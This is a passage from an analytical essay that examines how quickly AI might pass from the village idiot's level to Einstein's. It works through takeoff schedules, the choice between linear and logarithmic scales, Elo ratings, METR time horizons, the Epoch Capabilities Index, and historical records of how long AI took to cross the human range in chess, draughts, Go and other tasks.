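Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) uses two of these equations to set out a common view of AI progress. On this view, AI improves at a constant rate set by human engineering ability while humans build it, then in proportion to its own intelligence once it can design itself. The essay treats both equations with caution. The problems may get harder as the systems get smarter, in which case growth won't be proportional. Even proportional growth may start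 out slower than the human-driven progress it replaces. In the 70-year example, people raise AI by about 1.4 points a year. An AI at level 95 that improved itself by 1% a year would gain only 0.95 points in the first year, so progress would slow if it took over the work.

### The schedules in the *Superintelligence FAQ*

Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* gives two schedules with the same speed of progress but very different forecasts of when AI will match Einstein. In both, AI is as smart as a rat in 2020 and as smart as the village idiot in 2050. Reaching Einstein then takes another 70 years in the first schedule and five in the second.

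| Level | First scale | Date | Second scale | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

AI gains two points a year in both schedules, which differ only in where the scale places people. The human range is 140 points wide on the first scale and 10 on the second. AI takes fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein on the first schedule, and one year on the second. By 2060 on the second schedule, AI is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond the village idiot. (The dates in the first schedule are slightly off, because they fit an AI that starts from 0 in 2020, not from the rat's 10.)

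The FAQ argues for the second scale but not for the constant two points a year. It says the first scale is "loading the dice", because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million to get from chimps to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein came from random variation in existing brains, without any further evolution.

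The second scale doesn't follow from these figures. It gives 30 points each to the steps from rat to chimp and from chimp to village idiot. If points were proportional to evolutionary time, the step from chimp to human would get only three. AI would then reach human level in 2036 or 2037, eighteen months after it reached the chimp's level, and would need no time to get from an average person to Einstein. The author seems to have picked numbers that felt right after thinking about evolution. That is fine for an illustration, but it means that the date of 2055 is no better supported than the date of 2120.

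Evolutionary time may also be a poor measure of AI progress. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that for most of those millions of years, natural selection was mainly improving traits other than intelligence. A long stretch of evolution may therefore include little selection for intelligence, and developers who work only on intelligence could make the same progress quickly.

On the first scale, the second schedule would look like a huge acceleration. AI would gain ten points a year between the village idiot and the average human, then 100 points in a single year to reach Einstein. "Uniform speed" therefore has meaning only relative to a chosen scale, and steady progress on one scale can look like a leap on another.

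The FAQ has a third schedule, modelled on the history of computer Go, in which the speed does change. Some AIs show roughly a young child's abilities by 2047. In late 2065 AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult, and in 2066 it is far smarter than Einstein. The FAQ calls both this schedule and the one that ends in 2055 a "moderate takeoff", but here AI takes nineteen years to get from a young child's level to beyond Einstein's, which would seem quick only if you ignored the first eighteen years.

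### Davis's objection

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) calls it "true and important" that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse. But he denies that this is enough to show, as Bostrom believes, that AI will take far longer to get from a mouse's level to an ordinary person's than from there to Einstein's. One reason he gives is that researchers know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those that everyone has, because the exceptional ones are much rarer. AI may therefore be slow to cross the last stretch even if it is short.

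Davis is right about the logic, but the reason he offers is less convincing. It applies to developers who have to understand a mental process before they can build it. AlphaGo's developers didn't need to know what made Lee Sedol exceptional, because the program learned by playing an enormous number of games. Davis also doesn't say how large the slowdown would be, and the narrower the human range is, the larger the slowdown must be to make the crossing slow. In the 70-year example, AI progress would have to fall to a nineteenth of its earlier speed for crossing the human range to take as long as reaching it. A narrow range doesn't rule out a slowdown, and it supports the prediction of a quick crossing only by making a modest slowdown matter less.

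Davis notes that Bostrom has a separate reason to expect a fast crossing, which is that developers could turn a machine with human intelligence into a superintelligence by making it bigger and faster. Davis replies that running faster only saves time, since a machine that runs a tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times as long. That is true, but the question is how long the crossing takes, so saving time matters. A machine that did ten years of AI research in one year would produce the results sooner, even if a slower machine could eventually have produced them too.

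Davis's more basic complaint is that Bostrom's equations treat intelligence as a single number. He thinks the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence depends heavily on this simplification. He has a point, since progress can't have a uniform speed if intelligence isn't a single number.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's equations come from a formula that is supposed to describe the speed of progress:

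rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, Grace calls the formula "true by definition". If a hundred researchers raise an AI's intelligence by two points in a year, its recalcitrance is 50 researcher-years per point. If they manage only one point the next year, it has risen to 100. The formula can't be wrong, because some value of recalcitrance will fit any history of AI, fast or slow, but this also means it can't be used to predict anything until someone supplies the values.

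Writing *O*(*x*) for optimization power and *R*(*x*) for recalcitrance when AI is at level *x*, the crossing time becomes

*T* = ∫ *R*(*x*) / *O*(*x*) d*x*.

Speed stays uniform only if effort and recalcitrance change in proportion, for instance if the number of researchers doubles as the work becomes twice as hard. If effort in the 70-year example rises tenfold when AI reaches the human range, AI crosses the range in about four months if recalcitrance stays the same, but in 37 years if recalcitrance rises a hundredfold. Bostrom's formula allows either outcome, and any other speed at any other level.

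By Grace's account, Bostrom thinks recalcitrance follows different patterns for different ways of increasing intelligence. It rises steeply for improving people's intelligence through diet and public health, because the easy gains soon run out. For genetic enhancement, he expects it to fall as the methods improve and then rise again. It is high for whole organisations, since the world puts vast effort into improving them but becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He finds it hard to judge for AI algorithms, though he thinks it could be very low if only one last insight is missing. It could also be low for hardware, since a project with enough money can buy more.

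Bostrom uses the village idiot in this chapter only to support his suggestion that people overestimate the recalcitrance of AI. One reader in Grace's group objected that this explains how someone could mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not why recalcitrance would be low. The reader seems to be right. Someone who has overestimated the difficulty should lower their estimate, but the diagram doesn't show by how much, or whether the corrected estimate would be low.

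Grace also reconstructs, in ten steps, Bostrom's case for a takeoff lasting minutes to years. None of the steps assumes that human minds are close together in intelligence. Several are assumptions about effort and recalcitrance, such as that recalcitrance will fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level, and that it won't grow much from when AI does most of the work of improving itself until it reaches superintelligence. Grace doesn't think the argument succeeds, but it is at least about speed, and if it did succeed, it would work just as well if the human range were wide.

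Grace made a quick check on whether extra effort speeds up progress, choosing renewable energy before she knew what the figures would show. Rich countries' funding for it rose steeply in the early 1980s, but the measures of technical progress hardly responded, and she found some of them "shockingly straight". Brundage cites this as a reason to doubt that a surge of effort would produce an intelligence explosion. Renewable energy is only one technology, and Grace says she hadn't looked into it further. Still, progress there stayed roughly uniform despite the extra funding, so someone defending the uniform-speed premise could fairly cite it.

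Yudkowsky later treated the speed as something that needed its own investigation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he posed open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself further. He wrote that these questions had received little attention. Answering them would help determine *v*(*x*), which his diagram does not specify.

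### Why human level might be nothing special

People who expect a quick crossing can defend uniform speed by asking why progress should change speed at human level. Human intelligence is limited by facts about our species. The FAQ suggests, for example, that human brains may have stopped growing because larger heads wouldn't fit through the birth canal. Computers have no such limit. On this view, the village idiot's level and Einstein's have no special significance for a machine, so anyone who predicts a slowdown between them should be able to explain what would cause it.

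This is a good argument, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI will meet one serious obstacle, which is as wide as the human range and equally likely to begin anywhere from zero to ten times the best human's score. On the example's scale, that is anywhere from 0 to 1,000 points. The obstacle touches the human range only if it begins between 90 and 100, which has a 1% chance. Without a reason to place the obstacle near human level, a forecaster should mostly expect it elsewhere.

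AISafety.info makes a similar argument in its popular introduction to AI risk. People occupy only a small part of the enormous range of sizes in the universe, and perhaps human intelligence is likewise a small part of the range of possible intelligence. If so, AI would probably "zoom past that window quickly". The introduction cites chess and Go, where AI went from matching the best players to being far stronger than them within years. But this evidence covers only AI's progress after it had already crossed the human range. A program could take forty years to go from beginner to champion and still be far stronger than the human champion five years later.

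Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* finds "no discernible principle" that would prevent an AI from becoming more intelligent than any person alive. If that is correct, the rate of progress *v*(*x*) never falls to zero in the human range, though it could still be very low.

The argument that human level is nothing special is as much a reason to doubt a sudden acceleration there as to doubt an obstacle. If an obstacle is unlikely to lie between the village idiot and Einstein, then a burst of speed that starts at the village idiot and carries AI past Einstein in a month is also unlikely. Without further information, the argument supports the 3.7 years in the example, and it supports four months no more than it supports 37 years.

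It also doesn't justify using the average speed over AI's whole history. If nothing is special about human level, AI's speed just inside the range should resemble its speed just below it. Suppose AI spent 60 of the 70 years getting to 45 points and covered the next 50 points in 10 years. It enters the human range at five points a year and should cross it in about one year. If instead it reached 85 points within 40 years and took 30 more to gain the last 10, it enters at a third of a point a year and should take 15 years to cross. Both histories have the same average speed. A forecaster who has recent measurements should use those and check whether the speed has been rising or falling.

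Progress could also change speed at human level. Humans build AI, and the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it is usually easier to improve something far less intelligent than oneself than something equally intelligent, so progress could slow. But it could also speed up, because AI is starting to do some of the research that goes into building better AI, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes, and may do more as it approaches human ability. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on the possibility that AI will one day face "a kind of wall", which human intelligence may face as well. If there were a wall at 101 in the example, just above the best human, and AI's speed of progress were proportional to its remaining distance from the wall, AI would take about 45 years to cross the human range.

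Until someone shows that one of these reasons applies, it is sensible to expect progress to continue at roughly its recent speed. That gives a first estimate of the crossing time, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

### How much speed the conclusion needs

AI can cross the human range quickly even if its speed varies, as long as it doesn't lose too much time in its slowest stretches. If *w* is the width of the range and *S* is the longest crossing time that would still count as short, AI's average speed has to be at least *w*/*S*.

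How demanding this is depends on *S*. In the 70-year example, AI moved at about 1.4 points a year before it reached the human range. To cross the five points within a decade, it has to average half a point a year, so progress could slow by more than 60% and the crossing would still count as short. To cross them within a year, it has to move almost four times as fast as before, and to cross them within a month, it has to move at 60 points a year.

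A forecast that AI will probably pass through the human range within a decade can therefore rely on a narrow range and a fairly cautious assumption about speed, but a forecast of a month depends mostly on a large acceleration, which has to be argued for. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* states its assumption openly. It predicts that hundreds of millions of AIs with human-level general ability could automate AI research and fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. One can debate this speed-up of at least tenfold directly, by asking what those AIs would work on and what would slow them down. But it would start only once AIs could do the research, and by then they would already have crossed much of the human range at whatever speed people had managed without their help.

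## How linear and logarithmic axes change the conclusion

Yudkowsky's diagram has no numbers along its line, so readers can't tell what a given length represents. How narrow the human range looks depends heavily on the scale. The same scores can fill a thousandth of a linear axis and half of a logarithmic one, while other scores look widely spread on a linear axis and close together on a logarithmic one. The choice of axis doesn't change how long AI takes to cross the range, because an axis that stretches the human range also stretches AI's progress within it.

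### Two invented scales

On a linear axis, equal lengths represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal lengths represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 50 to 100, because both double the score. A logarithmic axis therefore spreads out low scores and squeezes high scores together. It cannot show a score of zero, because repeatedly halving a positive score never reaches zero.

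If humans score from *a* to *b* and the axis runs from *m* to *M*, the share of it that they fill is

linear share = (*b* − *a*) / (*M* − *m*)

logarithmic share = log(*b*/*a*) / log(*M*/*m*).

Suppose that the scale runs from 1 to 1,000,000 and humans span 1 to 1,000. On a linear axis, humans cover about 0.1% of the scale, or 999 of 999,999 points. On a logarithmic axis, they cover half of it, or three of the six factors of ten.

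Suppose that a mouse scores 1, humans span 100 to 200, and the axis stops at the best human. On the linear axis, humans fill 100 of the 199 points, or about half. On the logarithmic axis, they fill one of about 7.6 doublings, or 13%.

Switching between linear and logarithmic axes has opposite effects on the two scales because we compare the human range with the space above it on the million-point scale and with the space below it on the mouse's scale. Both effects can appear on a single scale, as in the last row of the table, which keeps the mouse at 1 and humans at 100 to 200 but extends the axis to a million.

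| Human scores | Axis runs from | Linear share | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 to 200 | 50% | 13% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Anyone who calls the human range narrow should therefore say what they are comparing it with. The range below human level is the more useful comparison for forecasting the crossing time, because AI has already passed through it. The range above human level may be enormous, but its size doesn't indicate how fast AI will improve before reaching it.

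### Matching the axis to the pace of progress

If AI moves along an axis at a constant speed, the share of the axis that humans fill is also the share of time that AI spends in the human range. On a linear axis, constant speed means equal yearly gains. An AI that gains *g* points every year takes (*b* − *a*)/*g* years to get from *a* to *b*. On a logarithmic axis, it means equal yearly percentage gains. An AI whose score grows by a fraction *r* every year takes log(*b*/*a*)/log(1 + *r*) years to get from *a* to *b*, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

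Suppose AI takes a century to get from 1 to 1,000,000 on the scale where humans span 1 to 1,000. If it gains the same number of points each year, about 10,000, it passes the best human after five weeks. If it instead grows by the same percentage each year, about 15%, it takes fifty years to pass the best human.

The mouse's scale is closer to a real forecaster's situation because it includes AI's past progress. If AI took 40 years to get from the mouse's 1 to the lowest human's 100, equal yearly gains imply another 40 years before it matches the best human at 200, while equal yearly percentage gains imply six. After the first 20 years, AI would have been at about 50 with equal gains and at 10 with equal percentage gains. A forecaster can therefore use records of past progress, rather than how natural the scale feels, to tell which axis fits.

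AI progress may also not follow a straight line on either axis. If each doubling is quicker than the last, AI will spend less than 13% of the time it takes to reach the best human's level inside the human range. If its yearly gains keep shrinking, it will spend more than half of that time there.

### Relabelling the scale

A logarithm is only one way of relabelling a scale. One could also square every score, or replace each score *x* by *f*(*x*) for any increasing function *f*, so that better minds still get higher numbers. The width of the human range changes from *b* − *a* to *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*). AI's speed changes as well, from *v*(*x*) to *f*′(*x*) × *v*(*x*), where *f*′(*x*) is the amount by which the relabelling stretches the scale at *x*. With *y* = *f*(*x*), the crossing time is

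*T* = ∫ d*y* / [*f*′(*x*) *v*(*x*)] = ∫ *f*′(*x*) d*x* / [*f*′(*x*) *v*(*x*)] = ∫ d*x* / *v*(*x*).

The stretching cancels, so the crossing time is the same as on the original scale. The table shows this for the AI that improved by the same percentage each year and took 40 years to get from 1 to 100.

| Scale | Human range | AI's progress | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100 to 200 | grows 12.2% a year | 6 years |
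| Logarithm (base 10) of the score | 2 to 2.3 | gains 0.05 a year | 6 years |
| Square of the score | 10,000 to 40,000 | grows 25.9% a year | 6 years |

The AI is the same in every row. It passes the weakest and the best human on the same two dates, whatever scores people give those two humans.

As long as the best AI keeps improving, labelling each level of capability with the date AI first reaches it gives a scale on which the uniform-speed premise holds. AI advances one year per year on that scale, and the width of the human range is the crossing time. But using the scale to predict the crossing time is circular, because putting 2031 beside the village idiot and 2038 beside Einstein requires already knowing those dates.

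A forecaster can avoid the circular reasoning by finding a scale on which past progress was uniform and assuming that it will stay uniform. This is ordinary extrapolation, which fails if the trend changes. In the example, progress is uniform on the logarithmic scale for all 40 years before human level. It is also uniform on a second scale that matches the logarithm up to the lowest human and makes every step above that point four times as long. Assuming that progress stays uniform gives a crossing time of six years on the logarithmic scale and 24 on the stretched one, though both fit the past perfectly. Most people would sensibly choose the logarithm because it is simpler, but their forecast then relies on the simplicity of the trend, and the closeness of humans to each other gives it no further support.

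The same cancellation settles a dispute about Einstein. One side holds that he was only slightly more intelligent than the village idiot, but that scientific output is so sensitive to intelligence that this slight advantage had an immense effect. The other holds that he was vastly more intelligent and that output is proportional to intelligence. Some people object that these are the same model with intelligence measured on different scales. Suppose that Einstein produces a hundred times as much science as the village idiot. One can score their intelligence as 100 and 98 and say that each point multiplies output by ten, or score it as 100 and 1 and say that output equals intelligence. Both versions predict the same output for every mind, so no record of scientific work could distinguish them.

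The objection is right about that, and it undermines a common way of using the diagram. Someone who puts the two men at 98 and 100 may assume that AI gains a point a year and expect it to cross the gap in two years. Someone who puts them at 1 and 100 may also assume a point a year and expect it to take 99 years. They disagree about how fast AI will improve rather than about Einstein, because a point a year is a different rate of progress on each scale. A gain of one point a year on the narrow scale is a tenfold increase every year on the wide one, and only the person using the narrow scale expects AI to improve that fast.

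The two accounts can make different factual claims if something other than output defines the intelligence scale. For example, if intelligence means the computing power a machine would need to match a person, it is a factual question whether matching Einstein takes 2% more than matching the village idiot or a hundred times more. The scale can also be relabelled freely only if output depends on intelligence alone. If a dozen equally able scientists pursue different ideas and one happens to pick the idea that works, the difference in their output is due to luck, and relabelling intelligence can't account for it.

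Relabelling the axis keeps all minds in the same order, but changing which tasks count, or how much they count, can change that order and the dates when AI passes humans. Expertium (2025), in *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI can't be placed on a single line. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could write computer code and speak dozens of languages, but produced 401 words when Expertium asked for exactly 269. A commenter gave the same task to OpenAI's o3, which got it right. The commenter expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, a single line would be good enough to show the broad trend.

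### Elo ratings and chess hardware

Real scales vary in how meaningful their units are. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are miscellaneous collections, so their units depend on which tasks the designer happened to include. On a set of 300 mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points might come from better mathematical ability or from one new trick that solves 60 similar problems. The post objects less to scales whose units come from the activity itself, such as Elo ratings.

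The Elo rating measures chess players by their results against each other. If player A has rating *A* and player B has rating *B*, then, leaving draws aside,

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so the stronger player wins about 91% of the time. A gap of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. The same gap gives the same odds at every level, whether a 1700 plays a 1300 or a 2800 plays a 2400.

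Elo is already a logarithm. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that it comes from an underlying measure of strength with a true zero, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. Suppose that the human range in chess runs from 1300, a modest amateur, to 2800, about the level of a world champion. The range is 1,500 Elo points wide, and the champion has about 5,600 times the amateur's strength. A player at 2050 is halfway up the range in Elo but only 1.3% of the way up in strength. Someone can therefore make the same progress in chess look steady by plotting Elo or explosive by plotting strength.

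Plotting Elo itself on a logarithmic axis would be a mistake, because such an axis shows ratios, and ratios are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Elo has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all predictions unchanged but reduce the ratio between the ratings now at 2800 and 1300 from about 2.15 to 1.65. For the same reason, the share of the scale below the best human that the 1,500 points fill depends on where someone sets the bottom.

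Hardware adds another scale. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of computing hardware. To gain 1,500 points from hardware alone, a program would need

1,500 / 60 = 25 doublings, or 1,500 / 30 = 50 doublings.

Twenty-five doublings multiply the hardware by about 34 million, and fifty multiply it by about a million billion. If hardware doubled every 18 months, this would take between 37 and 75 years. (Grace puts the actual climb from beginner to champion at about four decades, with better programs as well as faster machines.)

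On a linear hardware axis, a chess program that needs one more doubling of hardware to match the champion is only halfway to the champion's position. Yet it is just 30 to 60 Elo points weaker, at most 4% of the human range. If hardware grows by the same percentage each year, Elo rises by the same number of points each year, so a chess programmer would plot hardware on a logarithmic axis and Elo on a linear one.

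The number of doublings depends on the program as well as on the players. Grace very roughly estimates that human brains gain about 300 Elo points per doubling in size. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, and its standard deviation (how much people typically differ from the average) is about 10% of the average. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is then about seven standard deviations of brain size, which corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess performance, that is worth roughly 300 points. At this rate, 1,500 points take five doublings, or 32 times the hardware.

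Grace calls each of the correlations problematic, and nobody has a brain seven standard deviations above average, so the result can't be tested on one. But the comparison shows that the width of the human range does little to determine how quickly AI will cross it. The same 1,500 points might span five doublings for one design and fifty for another. If hardware doubled every 18 months, the first design would cross them in seven or eight years and the second in 75.

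### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted logarithmic chart of AI progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take human experts. The tasks mainly involve software, and METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them, then averages the times of those who succeed. It fits a curve to each model's results, relating the chance of success to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it usually works several times faster than the expert.

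Time has a true zero, so ratios of time horizons are meaningful. An increase from one hour to a working month of 167 hours is 7.4 doublings. Each doubling takes up the same length on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis the last one, from about 84 hours to 167, takes up half of the distance.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for the models since 2024. The 7.4 doublings that take AI from an hour to a working month would take four years at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one. METR published these figures about a month before it corrected an error in its measurements in March 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts recent growth a little lower, at tenfold a year, and says the pace will probably drop again in 2026 or 2027. The post attributes the recent speed to extra spending on training by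 trial and error, which can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large share of the total.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic axis to the linear one. But if the doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, progress wasn't uniform on the logarithmic axis either. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, takes the logarithm of METR's horizons to make progress roughly linear. It still finds strong evidence of acceleration, and several curves that predict different futures fit about equally well.

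METR also warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at most of it. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 of the 7.4 doublings, so a forecaster who expects month-long tasks within two years is extending the trend across almost half of the logarithmic distance without reliable measurements. On a linear axis, this part is 91% of the distance, but that figure exaggerates the problem because AI would spend 91% of the time there only if its progress became linear.

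METR also warns against treating the horizons as a measure of AI's ability to do jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work is messier and draws on years of familiarity with a project. An eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

An hour and a month are task lengths, so the interval between them doesn't represent the human range from the village idiot to Einstein. Finding that range would require measuring people's own horizons. Lewis reports that the people METR hired would have a horizon of about an hour and a half on its tasks, though he also doubts that the scale should be read literally as capability. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. On a linear axis, the 426-minute step between them is longer than the distance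 from zero to Opus 4.5, which would make one update a greater advance than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic axis, the step is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for the climb from one minute to 293.

Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how people work. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with how far its difficulty exceeds their ability:

time taken ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability).

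A child might need weeks with a textbook to do what a doctoral student in mathematics does in a few minutes, yet few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If Lewis is right, steady gains in ability will look like exponential growth in time horizons, whether a human or a machine makes the gains. He admits that one could insist that time is the real measure of ability. But then people also differ by many factors of ten, so an AI could be a hundred times better than the average person and still be far below the best. To illustrate these differences, he asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

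This is a problem for the narrow-range argument, because AI's growth looks most explosive on a linear scale, where the human range is probably enormous. Taking logarithms makes humans look close together again, but it also makes AI's progress look slower and steadier.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and chooses the values so that the formula

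expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

matches the actual results as well as possible. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The index's unit is a convention. Epoch stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, scores 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Because the zero point is also arbitrary, a 10% higher score doesn't mean a model is 10% more capable. Lewis notes that an earlier version of the index gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7.

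Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that this spacing comes from the formula. A different curve would space the models differently, and a clipped straight line fits the data about as well as Epoch's curve. He compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because psychologists defined it that way. In his view, the data support only a ranking from worse to better. The objection is sound but less damaging than it may seem, because Lewis himself expects the chart's broad shape to hold under most other curves.

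The yearly gain has been constant only within periods. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI also finds a difference between types of model. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year in a nearly straight line, compared with 6 for models without this step. Someone who assumed in early 2024 that progress on the index would continue at 8 points a year would have expected a 20-point gain to take two and a half years. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was released less than fourteen months after it.

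Part of the change may come from the benchmarks. Lewis notes that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, and that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The index may have tilted towards what the new models do best. Changing which tasks count could alter the apparent pace in a way that relabelling couldn't. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but WeirdML, a single benchmark without this mixture of old and new tests, shows no acceleration. Epoch thinks this may be because developers haven't trained models for its unusual conditions.

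Lewis describes the straight line of Epoch's index and the steep curve of METR's horizons as "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". The figures support this. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which lies between METR's figures of 89 and 196 days. Much of the difference between the steady improvement on Epoch's chart and the explosion on METR's therefore comes from the choice of y-axis. Neither chart yields a crossing time for the human range, because neither marks where that range begins and ends.

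### IQ and computing power

One attempt to put people and AI on the same logarithmic scale uses effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods. If a better method gets the same result from a tenth of the computing power, that counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. By this estimate, human IQ spans nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which would make the human range surprisingly wide.

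AI typically goes from 10% to 90% on a benchmark when effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude. People go from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering a typical IQ question correctly when IQ rises by about 50 points. If these are the same kind of improvement, 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute. Nearly everyone has an IQ between 55 and 145, a range of 90 points, so the human range would span 90/50 = 1.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of about 63.

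The conversion is the weak step because it compares whole benchmarks, which mix easy and hard problems, with single IQ questions. A mixture takes longer to master than any one of its problems, so a fair comparison might show AI mastering single questions over half an order of magnitude. That would halve the width of the human range to 0.9 orders of magnitude. People who make the argument allow for 25 to 100 IQ points per factor of ten, which puts the range between a factor of 8 and a factor of 4,000.

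Supporters also note that success rates follow a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against IQ for people and against the logarithm of compute for AI, and they take this as a sign that this is the natural scale of intelligence. Lewis's objection to Epoch's index applies here too. Modern IQ tests assume an S-shaped curve when they set the spacing of the scores, so finding one afterwards is weak evidence. He also notes that a model with ten times the effective compute isn't necessarily ten times as capable. People's brains don't differ in size by a factor of 63 either, and in the sample of 46 men that Alexander used, the largest was less than one and a half times the size of the smallest. If the factor means anything, it describes what a machine would need to imitate the difference between people, and a machine that learns differently from a brain might need much more or much less.

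Even if the estimate is right, AI could cross the human range quickly. By rough estimates, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that pace AI would gain 1.8 orders of magnitude in under two years. Direct testing suggests a slower crossing. On one set of IQ questions that the testers kept off the internet, the best AI scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by mid-2026, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, AI would take six years to cross the 90-point range. Its uneven skills may have lowered its scores on a test designed for people.

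Whether a factor of 63 is wide depends on the axis. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years before AI reached the bottom of the human range, and then kept growing at that rate until AI reached the top. On a linear axis, the human range would take up 98% of the distance from zero to the best human. On a logarithmic axis, it would take up 15% of the distance covered since the start of the ten years, because AI would cross it in 22 months out of nearly twelve years.

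## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

AI has already gone from a beginner's level to beyond the best human's in several skills, and there are rough records of when. They show how long AI took to reach the human range and how long it then spent inside it, so they can be used to test the uniform-speed premise for those skills. Among the cases below, the quickest full crossing took three years and the slowest almost half a century.

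Most of the dates come from AI Impacts, whose researchers looked for three events in each skill: the first attempt by a machine, the first machine as good as a human beginner, and the first machine as good as the best human. The crossing time is the time between the second and third events.

### The marks and the dates

Estimates of when AI reached beginner level vary in quality. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a chess beginner at 800 Elo and dates the first program of that strength to 1957. The date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 Elo in about 1950. AI Impacts used the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the crossing time.

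For English draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies on a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. There is little evidence of how well it played then, but by 1962 it had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) establishes only that programs were better than beginners by 1987. For the war game StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They gave Korzekwa the impression that a program could have beaten a newcomer as early as 1998, the year the game came out.

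ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. No scores from human beginners were available, so *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses scores from its own researchers and a few of their friends. Each person had five guesses at the category of each photograph. The five people who took the test got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%.

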